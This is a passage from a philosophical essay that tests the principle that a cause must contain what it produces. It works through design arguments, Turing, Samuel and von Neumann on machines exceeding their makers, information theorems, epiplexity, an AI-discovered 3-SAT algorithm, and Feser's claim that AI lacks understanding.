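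So the physical environment can supply the structure that makes a search succeed. If a field has 1,024 equal squares and only one is wet enough for a certain seed to grow, a seed that lands at random has a 1/1024 chance of reaching it. If rain washes the seed down a slope into one of the eight lowest squares, and the wet square is among them, the chance rises to 1/8. The slope supplies the same seven bits as the friend did, but without any knowledge of seeds being involved.

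Dembski answers that this only moves the problem, because the helpful structure needs a source too. His argument has a simple form:

1. A helpful environment arises with probability *r*, and the search then succeeds with probability *q*.
2. So the chance of success by this route is *r* × *q*.
3. This can't exceed *p*, the total chance of success by all routes.
4. So *r* is at most *p*/*q*.

With *p* = 1/1024 and *q* = 1/8, *r* is at most 1/128. Finding the right environment then requires at least the seven bits of information that the environment later provides.

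The arithmetic is correct, but *p* has two meanings in it. In the definition of active information, *p* is the chance of success in an imaginary blind search. In step 3, it must be the total chance of success in the actual world, counting all the ways that helpful environments arise. The two are equal only if environments arise as blindly as the imaginary search picks candidates. Nobody has shown that they do, and water runs downhill regularly, not just one time in 128. If it always runs downhill, the seed's total chance is 1/8, and step 4 sets no limit on *r* below 1.

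The comparison with conservation laws is also misleading. A billiard ball loses the energy it gives away, but the slope can help a thousand seeds without becoming less able to help the next. Active information also depends on which outcome we choose to measure. The slope provides seven bits towards the wet square, but makes seeds less likely to reach a dry one higher up, so active information is not a quantity stored in the slope. Saying that the slope has seven bits means that it can make a certain outcome 128 times as likely. This is virtual possession expressed as a number, and it satisfies only the broad version of the principle.

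Dembski can still ask why the world has slopes, gravity and laws that make evolution possible. That is a reasonable question, but it is about physics, not whether mutation and selection can produce new species. George quotes Dembski's earlier concession that a designer might have arranged the laws of physics so that life would emerge by Darwinian means. In that case, Dembski wrote, biologists would "rightly discard" intelligent design as superfluous.

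Polis would welcome such a designer, since he holds that God's plan for the species was already present in the initial state of the universe and its laws. Pruss sees a difficulty in views of this type. If someone drops a thousand coins and 485 land heads, we can explain the result by the high probability, about 99.9 per cent, of getting between 450 and 550. But if that person chose the angle and speed of every coin to guarantee such a result, the probability no longer explains it. Similarly, if God set up the universe so that human beings were bound to appear, it would be false that they appeared because evolution made intelligence reasonably likely. Pruss's argument concerns only the role of chance, so mutation and selection could still be how human beings came about.

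Advocates of design need another premise to get from information to a mind. *St. Thomas Aquinas on Intelligent Design* defends one from Stephen Meyer, who argues that DNA carries meaningful content and that minds are the only known cause of such content. But whether DNA had a mindless origin is the question in dispute, so we cannot exclude DNA from the known cases and then use the other cases to decide its origin. The minds we know best are also human, and human brains could not grow without DNA. Generalising from experience would therefore support the conclusion that DNA comes before minds at least as well as the reverse.

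## Whether a machine can have more intelligence than its makers gave it

On Darwin's theory, nothing that shaped the first minds had a mind itself, but the people who make machines can think. So the containment principle seems to allow people to build a machine that thinks, but not one that thinks better than they do.

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, made a related claim in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) quotes her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and offers several answers.

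Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines of her day and had not ruled out a machine that could think for itself. The Engine was also a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too with the right program.

A stronger form of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." This is weaker than it sounds, because a coin toss can surprise us too, and Turing admitted that many of the surprises came from careless calculation. Turing's better argument was that the objection relies on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*,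 wrote that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program" it receives. That is true, but someone still had to discover Euclid's theorems, even though they are the logical consequences of his axioms.

Turing also proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. Lovelace's remark does not fit such a machine, because the teacher can order it to learn a task without knowing how to do the task.

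A teacher's ignorance does not prove that the pupil is cleverer. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing what it was. Turing noted that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, the amount of information the pupil receives from the teacher can't exceed their total number. A machine told only whether it won or lost each of 1,000 games gets at most 1,000 bits from its teacher, about as much as a typed sentence of 125 characters, but it can also learn from the games themselves.

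### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His best example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM.

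Programs of this type score each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a piece has a weight of 3 and a free square a weight of 1. A move that wins one piece but loses four free squares then scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the program ranks it below a move that changes nothing, which scores 0. A learning program also uses past games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses. If it raises the weight of a piece to 5, the same move scores 5 − 4 = 1 and ranks above a move that changes nothing.

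Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs played markedly better than their programmer. He accepted that the list of factors was rigid, but thought that the moves and the weights showed originality.

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints extracts in which he writes that a machine does not work by magic and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He adds that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

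Samuel's words "put in" have two meanings. He had put in a procedure for finding good weights, but not the weights, which he could not have predicted. If putting in the procedure counts as putting in whatever it leads to, his claim is true of every program and sets no limit on what programs can do. An essay in The American Scholar similarly describes the computer as a device that "preserves our thoughts in executable form", but nobody had thought of those weights before the program found them.

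Samuel's claim about intentions is better, because winning at checkers was his goal and the program had no other. The choice between magic and an illusory will is less convincing. Many philosophers think that people are entirely physical and still have wills, so they would not accept that either follows.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about what machines could do than their words suggest. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's and criticised him for assuming that tasks that were difficult for computers were impossible. Samuel called Wiener's fear of automation "largely unjustified". Wiener had complained that people used the saying about machines to conclude that a machine must always remain under its makers' control. That doesn't follow. Wiener argued that even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they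 may understand it too late to stop it.

### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann found a better reason than Samuel's to think that a product must be inferior to its maker. In a 1949 lecture quoted in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, he observes that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that can make another "must contain a complete description" of it and rules for assembling it. Complexity would then fall at each step from maker to product. Yet living things have had descendants more complex than themselves. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* presents his theory as an attempt to explain this contrast.

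A machine that copies itself seems even harder to build. It would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways:

1. A constructor reads a description, which we can picture as a tape, and builds whatever machine it describes.
2. A copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
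3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.
4. The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The machine avoids the endless series by copying the tape instead of building it from a description, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. Biologists later found that cells treat DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

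In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann adds a description of another machine, *F*, to the tape. The whole system then reproduces itself and also makes an *F*. If an accident alters the description of *F*, the offspring can still reproduce, but they make something different and pass the change on. Von Neumann compares this to a non-lethal mutation. *From Idea to Reality* explains that such machines could evolve to perform increasingly complex tasks in addition to reproducing.

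He concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. He did not say where the level was, and the lecture only sketches the theory. The important step is that the constructor is universal, so a constructor of fixed size can build larger and larger machines from longer and longer tapes. Similarly, a player piano can play pieces written long after it was built, provided that someone punches the rolls.

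A defender of containment can answer that each machine is no more complex than the maker and its tape together. This is true when the copying is perfect. When a copying accident lengthens the tape, the defender has to count the accident as part of the cause. But an accident contains no design, and most do harm. If selection preserves the rare useful ones, later machines can do things that neither the first machine nor any of the accidents could do.

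Turing had suggested a similar threshold for minds, which he compared to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He wondered whether a machine could be "supercritical" like those few, though he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

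In the discussion after the 1948 lecture, von Neumann also showed how a machine can be better than any of its parts. Suppose that a computer makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations on average, and that a problem takes 10¹² operations. It will make about 100 errors, so its answer is worthless. Now connect three such computers, compare their results after every operation, and let all three continue with the majority's result. This arrangement can fail only if two computers make an error on the same operation. The chance of that over the whole problem is about

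10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²⁰ = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 33 million. An engineer who can't build a reliable computer can therefore build a reliable system out of three unreliable ones.

### Two theorems about information

Two theorems come closer to the containment principle than anything in Descartes or Locke, and mathematicians have proved both. The first is the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X*. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, which we write as *X* → *Y* → *Z*, then

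I(*X*;*Z*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*)

Suppose eight equally good horses run a race, so naming the winner takes 3 bits. A blurred photograph of the finish rules out six horses and leaves the other two equally likely to have won, which gives us 2 of those bits. No software can work out from the photograph alone which of the two won.

The proof is short. We can count what *Y* and *Z* together reveal about *X* by starting with either one:

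I(*X*;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = I(*X*;*Z*) + I(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The second term on the left is what *Z* adds for someone who already has *Y*, which is zero because *Z* comes from *Y*. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(*X*;*Z*) can't be greater than I(*X*;*Y*).

The second theorem concerns single objects instead of probabilities. The algorithmic information in a string of symbols, K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program *p* prints *x*, then

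K(*x*) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p* or *x*. To print *x*, we can always print *p* and then run it, and *c* is the length of the instructions for doing that. The output therefore has at most a fixed amount more algorithmic information than the program.

Here is a program of fewer than a hundred characters in the language Python:

```
n = 2
while True:
    if all(n % d for d in range(2, n)):
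        print(n)
    n += 1
```

A program can list the primes by trying each whole number from 2 upward and printing those that no smaller number above 1 divides. Given enough time, it would print all 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The list would fill hundreds of thousands of pages, and cryptographers and mathematicians use primes. Yet the list contains hardly more algorithmic information than the program and the number at which to stop. A programmer who knows what a prime is can write the program without knowing whether 1,000,003 is one.

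So the second theorem limits neither skill nor how useful an output can be. A few pages of code can specify the rules of chess and a search of every continuation from any position. Since this code determines perfect play, a complete table of perfect moves has hardly more algorithmic information than the rules. But no computer could finish the search, and a person who knows only the rules is a beginner. Algorithmic information is also a poor measure of rank, because a page of coin tosses has more of it than a page of Euclid.

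The data processing inequality limits knowledge of facts that could have been otherwise. For example, a machine with no data about mountains can't work out the height of Mont Blanc. But whether 1,000,003 is prime isn't a matter of chance, so in information theory, learning the answer provides zero bits. When *X* is a fact like this, both sides of the inequality are zero, and it doesn't limit who can discover the answer.

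Gregory Chaitin used algorithmic information to prove one limit on ability. For any consistent formal system of the usual kind, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has algorithmic information greater than *L*, although nearly all strings do. This limits machines that prove theorems, but it applies equally to a mathematician who uses the same system, so it does not give the makers an advantage over the machine.

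### What computation can add

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measures give odd results because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero used no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure, both easy to describe. It became far better than any human player, yet the two theorems seem to imply that it learned almost nothing.

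They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is relative to an observer with limited time. Suppose that *X* is a set of data, and consider only programs that can calculate probabilities for *X* within a time limit *T*. Of these, choose the program *P* that gives the smallest total for

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term, |*P*|, is the length of the program in bits. This is the epiplexity of *X*, and it measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data using the program's predictions, and it measures what still looks random. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that treats every outcome as equally likely.

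On these measures, computation can add apparent randomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the key has *k* bits and the string has *n*, the string has only *k* bits of information in the classical sense. But Finzi and colleagues prove that it has close to *n* bits of randomness for an observer with limited time and no key. The string's epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the generator adds no structure. The result applies only if such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

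The Game of Life can add structure too. An observer with unlimited time could predict any pattern by applying the rules, but one with less time does better to learn which objects appear, such as gliders, and what happens when they collide. According to Finzi and colleagues, a model that contains all this can be a longer program than the one that generated the data. So a learner can end up with more structure than the rules had.

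*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity can collapse if someone gives the learner the code that generated the data. A defender of containment could therefore say that the structure was already in the code and computation only revealed it, as Sāṃkhya philosophers said of the pot in the clay. This is right in one sense, but the question was about intelligence, and much of what intelligent people do is bring out what is implicit in a set of rules. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity does not measure usefulness, since the structure a model learns may not help with a given task.

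### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

A recent discovery tests the graded version. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the underlying problem, which is how long it takes to find out whether some choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables makes an expression true. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions with three parts each, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and at least one part of every condition must hold.

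With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can try them all. Faster methods existed, but their running times still grew exponentially, so adding some fixed number of variables doubled the time. The exponential time hypothesis was that no method could avoid this exponential growth. Computer scientists had relied on it for about 25 years to argue that many other problems are hard.

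The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If that power were √*n*, for example, going from 100 variables to 121 would double the running time, but starting from 10,000 variables, doubling it would take 201 more. The method also counts all the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and there is a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean can verify.

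On this problem, the model did better than its makers and the specialists whose work was available to it. This refutes the graded version if ranking higher means being better at solving problems. But the graded version can also rank things by kind, as Aquinas did with life, sensation and understanding. The model's makers understand mathematics, so even a machine that understood it much better would not be of a higher kind. Pruss took a similar view of the robot that builds a smarter one. On this reading, the model's result does not refute the principle, but the principle sets no limit on how much better than its makers a machine can become.

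A defender of the limit can reply that the training data already contained the algorithm virtually. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the algorithm certainly builds on earlier work. Anthropic lists 92 references, including studies of satisfiability and a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Still, no author had combined this work into a method that refutes the hypothesis. If the texts contained the algorithm only in the sense that it could be derived from them, they contained it virtually, as every cause contains its effects. Euclid's axioms contained his theorems in the same sense, but proving the theorems is a greater achievement than reading the axioms.

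The defender might say that the combined abilities of everyone who wrote the texts exceed the model's. This is more reasonable, since thousands of mathematicians together may have been able to find the algorithm. But it doesn't work for AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games and still surpassed everyone. Its makers gave it a good method of learning, and the player this method produced would have beaten them.

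Another reply is that the model is only an instrument, like the axe in Aquinas's example. But Aquinas's craftsman already had the couch in mind. The model's builders did not have this algorithm in mind, even if they wanted an answer about 3-SAT. If the algorithm's intricacy must exist in its cause, as Descartes would have said, the model is the obvious place to look for it.

### Ability and understanding

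The most serious reply is that the model showed ability without understanding. A calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, but few people think it knows what a number is. On this view, the model produced a correct algorithm but had no thoughts about it, so its makers gave it no intelligence.

Feser defends this view in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, which answers an article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors. They argued that AI already has human-level intelligence because it can do so many of the cognitive tasks people do. Feser objects that this is like defining gold as a yellow metal, a definition that also fits pyrite. In his view, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics normally results from that capacity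 but is not the same thing.

In his main argument, Feser says that computers respond to the physical properties of symbols (their syntax) and not to what the symbols mean (their semantics), a distinction the philosopher John Searle made famous. Because the shape of a word usually goes with its meaning, a good program can produce what a person who understood the words would write. Feser compares such programs to stage magicians, whose methods can only imitate magic, however convincing their tricks become. He thinks more data and better algorithms would likewise produce only a better imitation.

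Feser is right that performance alone does not settle the question, and anyone who defines intelligence by a list of tasks settles it by definition. If the argument about syntax is sound, no achievement counts against it, including the 3-SAT algorithm.

The comparison with magic, however, assumes that understanding requires something beyond ordinary physical means. Real magic requires this by definition, which is how we know that sleight of hand is not magic, but nobody has shown that understanding does. Nerve cells respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, so the argument would also show that brains do not understand anything. Feser could accept that conclusion because he follows Aquinas in holding that the human intellect is not material. Anyone who thinks that people understand with their brains has to reject the argument or find a difference between brains and computers that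 it does not mention.

One of the two main replies, that the training data already contained the algorithm, applies the containment principle, but it succeeds only under the broad version, which rules nothing out. The other, that the machine merely simulates intelligence, depends on a view of what intellect is. It would apply just as well to a computer that had come together by accident, so it does not use the containment principle.

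Anyone who relies only on the principle should find it easier to believe that a machine could understand than that understanding evolved from mindless matter, because the machine's makers have understanding themselves. A follower of Aquinas can still deny that they could give understanding to a machine, since Aquinas held that not even parents give their child an intellect.
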